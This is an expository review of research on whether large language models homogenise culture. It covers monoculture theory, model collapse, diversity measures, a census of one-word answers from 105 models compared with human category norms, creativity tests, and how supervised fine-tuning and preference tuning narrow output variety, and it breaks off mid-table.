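# Homogenisation of AI model outputs: the societal risk and the evidence for it

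## The argument that shared AI models could narrow culture

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a set of outputs relative to a stated comparison set. In AI research, the term refers to a concern about generative models, which produce text or images on request. These include the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies supply the dominant models, and millions of people ask them for emails, essays, stories, business ideas and advice. If the models give similar answers to similar requests, writing, pictures and ideas may become less varied overall, even while each user gets something useful.

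### Six claims in a chain

The argument runs through six claims. Each could be false while the others hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| One model's answers to a request vary little | Many answers from the model to the same request, next to answers from people |
| Different models agree | The same requests to models from several companies, with an estimate of how often they would agree by chance |
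| The shared answers lean toward dominant groups | A reference distribution, such as population or survey data, and a consistent departure from it |
| People adopt the answers | Experiments that assign some people to write with a model and others to write alone |
| Public culture and information narrow as a result | Measurements of published work over years, with a way to separate AI from other causes |
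| Model-written text then trains later models and narrows them further | Knowledge of what training data contain, and experiments that train models in succession on realistic mixtures |

Shared models would narrow culture less if one of the steps in this argument did not hold. If a chatbot repeats itself but its competitors give different answers, a population that uses several chatbots still sees some variety. If people discard or rewrite what a model suggests, repetitive answers may never reach the public. Culture could narrow even if models did not lean toward dominant groups, but that lean determines whose ways of writing and thinking disappear.

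*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes a technical loop, in which models learn from model output, from a social loop, in which people and institutions select machine-derived language and pass it on. The social loop can change a community's language without anyone training a new model.

### Monoculture theory

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows one variety of crop. Writers on finance and computer security borrowed it to describe systems that fail together because they share a design. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even without a shock, and even when it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

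Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate ranking that a vendor gives to both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose the vendor's list puts A first and wrongly puts C above B. If both firms rely on the list, they hire A and C. If the second firm had used its own evaluator, it would have had some chance of ranking B above C.

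Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other does, even though total hiring quality would be higher if neither adopted it. The theorem proves that such algorithms exist, but not every shared algorithm has this effect. If both firms used a perfect ranking, they would make the best possible pair of hires. The loss also need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on it in a hiring market and concludes that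 monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied the effect on employers, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on applicants in *Picking on the Same Person*. They defined outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measured it by dividing the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate expected if the decision-makers' failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means no homogenisation beyond what the separate rejection rates imply. If two employers each reject half of all applicants independently, a quarter of applicants should be rejected by both. If 40 percent are, the ratio is 0.40/0.25, or 1.6.

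They used the ratio to test their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from common parts will fail the same people. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data produced more homogeneous outcomes. Results for shared foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed and depended heavily on the method of adaptation. Training only a thin layer on top of the shared model led to more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model. Sharing components is therefore a reason to suspect that two systems will agree, but researchers still have to measure how much.

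### Why each writer can gain while the group loses

Two writers can use the same phrase, but two firms cannot employ the same person, so the harm from agreement must arise differently in culture than in hiring. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) argues that it arises because standing out has value.

They represent a writer's style as a probability distribution over features such as word choices and sentence constructions. Each writer has a preferred style *r*, the shared model has a style *q*, and the writer adopts the style (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*. The number λ measures conformity, from 0 for a writer who ignores the model to 1 for one who adopts its style entirely. The writer's choice of λ depends on three weights: *b* for the benefit of being close to the model's norm, since readers and reviewers reward standard prose; *c* for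 the loss from straying from the preferred style; and θ for the benefit of being distinguishable from other writers.

In the simplest version, where all writers have the same weights and their quirks do not overlap, a self-interested writer conforms at the level λ = (*b* − θ)/(*b* − θ + *c*), provided *b* exceeds θ. A planner maximising the total outcome would count θ twice, because one writer's distinct style also helps the others stand out. That gives λ = (*b* − 2θ)/(*b* − 2θ + *c*), provided *b* exceeds 2θ. Each writer ignores the benefit to others, so writers conform more than the planner would choose even when none of them makes a mistake. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, self-interested writers choose two-thirds conformity and the planner would choose one-half. Variety in the model is proportional to (1 − λ)², so the planner's population is 2.25 times as varied.

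Holding out does not protect a writer who values distinctiveness, because the range of styles against which they stand out still narrows as others move toward the shared norm. If θ is zero, the two answers are the same and convergence is ordinary, useful standardisation, as may well be the case for a safety notice or the methods section of a paper.

The result also depends on everyone using the same assistant. When Thejaswi and colleagues let each writer's model learn partly from that writer's own text, distinct styles could persist. In simulations with 100 writers, their diversity index after 200 steps rose from about 0.057 without personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation. The parameters are illustrative. The size of the predicted loss depends on how much writers value distinctiveness, which no one has yet estimated from real writers.

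### How models might narrow answers, and the harms alleged

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same request can produce different answers. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example requests and answers. In preference tuning, it learns to favour answers that people or other models judged better. A well-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

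Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) give the fullest statement of the cultural argument in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. According to Grimmett's University of Southern California news story, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published their case as an opinion paper in March 2026. The researchers contend that next-token prediction favours likely continuations and smooths over unusual ones. Training text overrepresents some languages and cultures, so in their account the models' answers drift toward the languages and cultures of English-speaking, wealthier populations in the Global North.

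A base model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce a rare phrase at its true rate if the software sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities, so prediction alone does not remove unusual phrases. For outputs to narrow, the model must fit its data imperfectly, the settings must discard improbable tokens, or post-training must reward conventional answers over odd ones. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) emphasises post-training, citing comparisons in which assistants showed less conceptual diversity than their base models.

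Sourati and colleagues sort the possible losses into language, perspective and reasoning. Writing style reflects a person's region, personality and social position, and a model that polishes everyone's prose in the same way can erase those traces. Perspective narrows if people adopt a model's framing of an issue as the normal one. The most ambitious claim is that models that always give explicit, step-by-step explanations might teach users to regard that way of reasoning as the correct one. As an example of the variety that could be lost, they describe research in which Menominee children in the United States often grouped animals by ecological relationship, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category.

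The argument is that society benefits from differences between people and would be harmed by losing them. Sourati and colleagues argue that groups solve problems better when their members approach them differently, and that many inventions recombine ideas from separate traditions. Rios-Sialer adds that rare cases can be unusually informative or consequential, and that communities with little presence in written records stand to lose most when rare outputs disappear. People who never use a chatbot may also be affected. Sourati told Grimmett that someone surrounded by people who speak and think in a certain way would feel pressure to align with them.

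These arguments are about the benefits of variety. It is a separate empirical claim that LLMs reduce the kind of variety that produces those benefits, and Sourati and colleagues concede that long-term studies of users are missing.

### When model output becomes training data

The last claim in the chain has attracted the most dramatic predictions. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained models on the output of earlier models and found that the rare parts of the original distribution disappeared, an effect usually called model collapse.

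*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the mechanism with a die. A fair die is rolled ten times, then reweighted to match the results. If no 2 comes up, the probability of a 2 becomes zero and stays zero in every later round. In ten rolls of a fair die, at least one face fails to appear about 73 percent of the time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) sets out how repeating this process for long enough, with no fresh data, leaves only one outcome.

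When AI models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material tends to disappear first. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved for simple word distributions that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text. A rare regional term would therefore disappear long before a common synonym. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as a problem of distributional inequity, in which the material lost is culturally or linguistically underrepresented.

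Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the popular account of model collapse depends on an unrealistic experiment. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any rise in error to the complete loss of variety. Many of the alarming results come from a "replace" design, in which researchers discard all data after each round and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. On the internet, by contrast, new synthetic text accumulates beside old human text, and when data accumulates, the average error of successive models stays bounded.

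Schaeffer and colleagues also consider how long total collapse would take. In the die-like model, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the amount of data in each round multiplied by the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. If each training set held close to the quadrillion tokens of public text, total collapse would take trillions of successive models. That rules it out as a practical concern, but doesn't settle how much would be lost early on. They expect some rare data to disappear, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

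Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a more realistic loop in which each round adds new human data and new model output to everything collected before. Under general conditions, the models converge on the true distribution of human data. Their error after *t* rounds shrinks roughly as *t*^(−*p*) or *t*^(−α), whichever is slower, where *p* describes how quickly the model learns from clean data and α is the human share of each round's new data. With a human share of 10 percent, the error may shrink very slowly, but it continues to shrink.

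A corollary of Wang and colleagues' theorem matters more for the cultural argument. If the incoming human data have a fixed bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. The theorem assumes that models do not affect human writing, whereas the homogenisation argument holds that people adopt the models' habits. If they do, new human text would carry the narrowing into the next model, and having plenty of it would not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Briesch and co-workers that added new real data in each round. The text stayed largely coherent but became less varied.

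### Objections to the argument

For many requests, users should want models to agree. Every model should give the same answer to a sum and the same date for a battle. The argument applies only where several answers are good, as with a story, a business name or a moral dilemma. Many questions have both factual and open parts. For example, accounts of why a war began should agree on the facts but could reasonably differ in emphasis. A study that pools factual and open questions will therefore count some accurate agreement as homogenisation.

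One objection is that cultural standardisation began long before AI. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places AI in a succession that runs from spoken language through writing, print and film to internet search, each of which changed how people learn from one another. Sourati and colleagues grant that global communication had already reduced linguistic variation before LLMs. They answer that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, while an LLM can supply the wording, the viewpoint and the line of reasoning together. That is a plausible reason to expect a larger effect, but it is not evidence that one has been measured. Anyone measuring cultural change must still avoid attributing to chatbots a decline that began before them.

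Other critics doubt that culture changes so easily. *AI与人* ("AI and People"; 刘, 2026), a report by Liu Xia for China's *Science and Technology Daily* covering a *Nature* feature of 1 September 2026, relates several of their points. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, notes that globalisation has reduced some large-scale counts, such as the number of languages, while new small cultures keep emerging. People also want to be distinctive, especially when they fear that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Some already avoid words that sound like AI.

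Writers' wish to be different works against homogenisation, and Thejaswi and colleagues include it in their mathematical model as the weight θ. The model also shows why this wish may not be enough, since each writer considers only their own benefit from standing out. Writers who avoid a few words known to be typical of AI can also still leave the AI's plot or argument unchanged.

A last objection accepts that culture narrows but disputes the consequences. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) attributes homogenisation to people deferring to a central instrument that compresses variation toward the mean. It then argues that knowledge in a uniform format is easier to recombine across fields, so sameness within fields could increase variety overall. To test this, researchers would have to count new combinations between fields as well as differences within each one.

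### Which variety, and at what level

Rios-Sialer separates lexical diversity, a broad vocabulary, from semantic diversity, a range of meanings, and argues that no measure of diversity is meaningful until someone specifies which differences matter and to whom. In one of his experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. Without any cue about gender, the stories defaulted to a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. A count of distinct words would miss this pattern. A model could also produce varied opinions that don't reflect the views of any actual community, and Sourati and colleagues ask how researchers could tell such synthetic variation from diversity that comes from experience.

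Variety also exists at several levels. Take a request for a short story about a lighthouse.

- Within one prompt, the question is how much a single model's stories differ when it answers the identical request a hundred times. Low variety here is intra-model repetition.
- Across prompts, the comparison is between that model's lighthouse story and its stories about a bakery or a war. They might all have a heroine of the same name and end in a reconciliation.
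- Across models, the comparison is between lighthouse stories from different companies' systems. High similarity here is inter-model homogeneity.
- Across users, the comparison is between the stories that people finally publish after adding their own details, choosing among drafts and editing.

Results at one level do not show what happens at the others. A model that always gives the same answer to a given request can still produce varied output across a population if people ask for different things. An idea can also look original to the person who receives it but be common across the group. 刘 reports that Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, compared 22 AI models with 102 people on tests of divergent thinking. The models' ideas were individually more original than the people's, but more alike as a group.

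### Measuring variety

One common approach turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1 when the directions match. Researchers average this score over every pair of answers to summarise the set. The method works on any kind of text, though text length can distort the result.

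Where answers fall into clear categories, Shannon entropy is more direct. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all categories, where *p* is the share of answers in each category. Entropy is zero if every answer is the same, and ln *N* if *N* different answers are equally common. Few people find logarithms intuitive, so researchers often convert entropy into an effective number by raising *e* to the power of the entropy. The result is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy as the observed mix.

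Suppose a model produces ten metaphors for memory. Eight compare it to a library, one to an archive and one to the tide. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639,

and the effective number is *e*^0.639, or about 1.9. Three metaphors appeared, but the set is about as varied as one divided evenly between two.

That calculation treats "archive" as no closer to "library" than "tide" is. The Vendi score accounts for partial resemblance. It takes a grid of the similarities between every pair of answers, divides it by the number of answers, and uses the eigenvalues of the result in place of the shares in the entropy formula. The eigenvalues describe how the grid's weight spreads over independent directions. As before, the final step raises *e* to the entropy. The score is still 1.9 if different metaphors have a similarity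 of zero, but it falls to about 1.5 if "library" and "archive" have a similarity of 0.9.

That second set has a mean pairwise similarity of 0.78. Ten different metaphors, each with a similarity of 0.78 to every other, would have the same mean and a Vendi score of about 2.5. The mean therefore cannot be used to tell whether one cliché dominates a set or all the metaphors in it are somewhat alike.

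None of these numbers shows homogenisation unless it is compared with a null, the value the measure would have if the effect under study were absent. For cosine similarity, the null is rarely zero, because answers to the same question share a topic and often a format. Entropy and effective number depend on how many answers a researcher collects. Ten rolls of a fair die show, on average, only about five of its six faces, and small samples likewise make any source look less varied than it is. Agreement between models also has a minimum set by their accuracy. Two models that each answer 90 percent of the same factual questions correctly must agree on at least 80 percent of them, even if they share no habits beyond being right.

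People have favourite answers too. If ten people asked for a metaphor for memory also split eight, one and one between three metaphors, the model's effective number of 1.9 would not be evidence that it had narrowed anything. If they gave ten different metaphors, their effective number would be 10, and the gap between 10 and 1.9 would be evidence of narrowing.

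## One-word answers from 105 models

Researchers who compare answers by embedding must decide how close two embeddings have to be for two answers to count as the same. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) of Cornell Tech avoided that question by asking for one-word answers, which can be matched exactly. Parikh gave each of 96 prompts to each of 105 models eight times, starting a new conversation each time. The models came from more than twenty labs and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. All but one of the prompts name a category with many valid members, as in "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other is "Pick a word." A script put each reply in lower case, kept only its last word, and merged plurals and spelling variants before the answers were compared.

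When Parikh compared free-form replies by embedding in a pilot, wordiness and formatting made the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5 look like the clearest outlier. Under the one-word limit, ERNIE was in the more conventional half of the panel and gave no unique answers.

A single word has no tone, plot or argument, so the census cannot show whether two models' essays or stories resemble each other. Exact matching and entropy both ignore partial resemblance between answers. Every prompt was in English, so the results may partly reflect English-language text.

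### Answer-choice surprisal

The census scores each model by how unexpected its answers are, given the answers of all the other models. The surprisal of an answer *a* is

*s*(*a*) = −log₂[(*n* + 1)/(*N* + *V*)],

where *n* is the number of times the other models gave that answer, *N* is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and *V* is the number of distinct answers, including any that only the scored model gave. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have infinite surprisal. A model's score is the average over all its answers, in bits. Each additional bit means that its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

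Suppose the other models named a tree 840 times, using ten distinct words, and 798 of those answers were "oak". Another "oak" scores −log₂(799/850), or about 0.09 bits. A tree they named 20 times scores about 5.3 bits, and one they never named scores about 9.7. A model that answered "oak" seven times and gave an unseen tree once would average about 1.3 bits, almost all of it from the unseen tree.

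### One answer dominates many categories

In the real data, "oak" made up 95 percent of answers to the tree prompt. Parikh found that a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, including "Sahara" for a desert (99 percent), "Everest" for a mountain (96 percent) and "hammer" for a tool (95 percent). In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 percent. Answers were least concentrated for the virtue prompt, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23 percent.

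The prompt "Pick a word" allowed any English word, but 372 of 816 answers (46 percent) were "serendipity". The next most common answer, "apple", appeared 44 times. The share of "serendipity" was 49 percent among the 87 models from major labs and 28 percent among the other 18, so small or unusual models did not cause the concentration.

Word frequency is a poor predictor of the modal answer, which was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in English text than "carrot", yet carrot made up 92 percent of the vegetable answers and potato only 4 of 828. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had drawn from the observed answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer's share would have averaged 12 percent instead of 63. Frequency still had some influence, since more common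 words tended to receive more answers within a category. Parikh measured only overall frequency, so the modal answers may still be the words most likely to follow each specific request. A word can be uncommon overall and still be the most likely one to follow a request for a tree.

Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same alternative. When they named an inventor other than Edison, it was Tesla 95 percent of the time. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and mango made up 77 percent of the fruit answers other than apple. Answers were also concentrated when the prompt asked for something unusual. In an earlier panel of 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain prompt, but durian and rambutan together made up 78 percent of the answers.

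The one-word limit might have forced models toward stock answers. To check, Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first answer in each reply. In this comparison, oak's share was 94 percent with the limit and 95 percent without it. Rose fell from 93 percent to 85 and blue from 81 to 77. The limit did change the answers in some categories of names. Picasso was the most common painter with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it. The ranking of models also changed, with a rank correlation between the two versions of only 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. The dominance of particular answers is therefore a firmer result than any one model's place in the ranking.

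The requested format also affects how varied the answers are. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, reran an earlier census of 31 prompts and asked for the answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41 to 64 percent, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and its share generally grew. Asking for the answer in square brackets instead slightly increased variety across the prompts. Software often requests JSON from a model, so people who use such software may get more uniform answers than people who chat with the model directly.

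### Which models stand out

Scores in the full census ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The next highest score was 3.68. Models that their developers or users had tuned for particular personas or communities averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading US labs and 1.59 for those from Chinese labs.

A high score can reflect either a steady unusual preference or scattered answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 mainly because its answers changed from run to run. Parikh separated the two effects by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. The main census requested a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0, the software should always take the most probable token.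 At that setting, WizardLM-2 fell to 0.94 bits, the lowest score of all, while Phi-4 lost about 2 bits but still had the highest score. The check is far from complete because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature request, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

Some of the conformity comes from how companies run their models. Twenty-five models that let users switch off reasoning (text that a model generates to work through a request before it answers) averaged 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. DeepSeek v3-0324 and DeepSeek v3.2 descend from the same base model but scored 1.61 and 3.23, which suggests that later training also affects conformity.

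Models from the same family also shared some rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers was from the same family. About 43 would be expected from the models' general tendencies. This similarity within families is small compared with what nearly all the models' answers have in common.

### The same categories put to people

As a human baseline, Parikh used category norms that James Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. US undergraduates listed as many members of each category as they could. Between 633 and 710 people responded to each category, according to Banks and Connell's *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (2022). Parikh took the first item on each person's list as the closest equivalent to a model's one-word reply.

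The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories the two studies shared. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of model answers and 36 percent of people's first answers.

| Category | Answer | People's first answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit | Orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 33% | 32% |
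| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

At these rates, three randomly chosen people would all say "oak" about 3 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for three randomly chosen models. Asking several chatbots a question like this one would add little variety to the answers.

Occupation and country were the exceptions. The difference for occupation was tiny. Most of the students named their own country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

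The pooled percentages reflect both repetition within each model and similarity between models, because each model answered eight times. To isolate agreement between models, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its single vote in each of the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The models left most of the human answers unused, but 92 percent of their votes went to an answer that at least one person had also given.

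The human baseline is limited because the students were listing many items, while the models had to give one, and because the wording differed in six categories. Models answered "diamond" 30 percent of the time when asked to "name a gemstone" and 88 percent of the time when asked for "a precious stone", the phrase in the norms. Parikh reran the six categories with the norms' wording on 44 models and used those results in the comparison.

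Norms also vary by time and place. Banks and Connell note that the dances Americans named most often were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, and ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004. Asked for sports, British participants thought first of soccer, rugby and tennis, while Americans thought of American football, baseball and basketball. A sample of people from many countries and age groups would probably give more varied answers than US students did, which would widen the gap with the models. But the choice of categories may have exaggerated the gap, because the models' top answers were more dominant in the 20 shared categories than in the census as a whole. The norms also contain nothing comparable to "Pick a word", so the 46 percent for "serendipity" has no human baseline.

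Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) matched the human and model tasks more closely in a study of word associations, *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*. They used a dataset in which 100 people gave the first words that came to mind for each cue, and gave three open models the same task 100 times per cue. Over 490 cues, people gave an average of 38.4 different first answers per cue, compared with 14.5 for Mistral-7B, 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. For "beach", 47 percent of people said "sand", while Qwen said it in all 100 runs. Raising the temperature to 2 increased the average to 33.8 for Mistral, though its answers became less typical of what people say, and to only 2.6 for Qwen.

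Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to one prototypical participant. One person who answered the same cue a hundred times might also keep saying "sand". Their results therefore show that repeated runs of a single model are a poor substitute for a population, but do not show whether a model varies less than an individual does.

### Creative tasks

Naming a tree takes no imagination, so models might agree there and still diverge on creative work. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this in *We're Different, We're the Same*, the comparison of 22 models with 102 people that Wenger described to *Nature*. *PNAS Nexus* published the research in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

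Participants and models took three tests. In the Alternative Uses Test, they listed uses for an everyday object, such as a book or a fork. In Forward Flow, they started from a given word and wrote a chain in which each word prompted the next. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives an example that begins with fire, candle, wax and hair and later reaches zebra. In the Divergent Association Task, they named ten nouns that were as unrelated to each other as possible.

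Wenger and Kenett scored originality by how far the words in a response were in meaning from each other or from the starting object. They measured variety as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between different respondents' answers. For these comparisons they used seven models from seven developers, so that closely related models would not inflate the agreement.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variety: models | Variety: people |
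|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the tests, but varied less on all three. On an enlarged set of objects, five Llama models were hardly more alike than models from unrelated companies, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445 respectively.

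These distances come from embeddings, so shared phrasing could have made the models' ideas look more alike than they were. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance was 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for the people. The gap halved from 0.28 to 0.14, so the form of the answers probably explains some of the original difference, but a substantial gap remained.

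The instructions also differed slightly, in that people were asked for "creative uses" and the models only for uses. This may have encouraged people to give more varied answers. In another condition, though, the researchers told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and offered them $200 for the highest score. The average distance rose to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people.

The Divergent Association Task compares words only within a single list, so a model can score well for originality by giving the same ten unrelated words every time. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on the task. GPT-4 beat the human average, but "microscope" appeared in 70 percent of its lists. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists. The most common word among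 people was "car", which appeared in 1.4 percent of their lists. The more creative half of the people had a higher average score than any of the models, the newest of which dated from June 2025.

### Whether newer models agree more

Across 58 models in the census from six developers, Parikh found that surprisal tended to fall with later release (rank correlation −0.27), but the pattern varied by developer. Surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 2.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, but some later ones gave less common answers, including Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98). DeepSeek's scores went up and down.

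Ordering models by release also mixes small, fast models with flagships. When Parikh compared only models of the same type, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. The evidence supports a decline at four developers but not a general one.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, a study from Wenger's group, found a more consistent trend. They gave the Alternative Uses Test and 100 open-ended requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and measured the cosine distance between answers from different companies' models within each period. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period,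 to keep companies with many models from dominating, and the trend was downward every time.

Separating small models from flagships weakened the trend in the census, but Patel and colleagues did not make this adjustment. They also did not control for answer length, which can affect embeddings. The decline was much smaller on the open-ended requests, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, so most of the evidence for growing similarity comes from lists of uses for ten objects.

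## Where in training the convergence appears

The contrast between the two DeepSeek models in the census suggested that the convergence appears during post-training, but didn't show at which stage. To find the stage, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save after each stage of training. Most companies release only the final model. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, come with checkpoints for every stage, so most of the evidence concerns them.

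### How each stage changes the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model to make the example answers more probable. Its training loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model assigns to each token in the examples. If 40 percent of the example metaphors for time are rivers, the loss is lowest when the model also produces "river" 40 percent of the time. SFT on varied examples therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers, though SFT on narrow examples does.

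Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved that the gap in variety between a model and its target shrinks to zero as the model fits the target better. They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. With too little data, the model can end up less or more varied than its target. They then trained four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model coincided more often than two people's answers did for three of the four models, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough survey data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

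Preference tuning works differently, because it rewards some answers more than others. In the standard formulation, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible outcome of that training:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where π₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty.

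Suppose a model compares time to a river 40 percent of the time, and to a thief and a tide 30 percent each. If all three comparisons receive the same reward, training leaves these shares unchanged. If the river's reward is 0.2 higher and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the river's relative weight grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and its share rises to 83 percent. Halving β raises the share to 97 percent. A slight preference for one answer can therefore almost eliminate others that people like nearly as much. With no penalty, the model would always give the answer with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes.

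The reward may also favour answers that were already common. Skobelev and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and co-workers that human raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. If the reward includes a bonus equal to α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability, the formula raises every probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, so shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent become 78, 20 and 2 percent, even though no rater meant to penalise variety.

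In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024), an early study, the effect of RLHF on output variety appeared to depend on the task. As Skobelev and colleagues describe the results, RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same input and across inputs, but made no meaningful difference to variety when models followed general instructions.

### Three training routes from one base model

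Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from each checkpoint. They measured diversity by the number of distinct word sequences, the cosine distance between embeddings, the Vendi score, and a classifier's prediction of whether answers contradict each other.

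The checkpoints follow three training routes. The reasoning line went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. The instruction line went through the same kinds of stages, but its SFT answers came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning text. The third route consisted only of reinforcement learning on the base model.

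The table gives the change at each stage in average cosine distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
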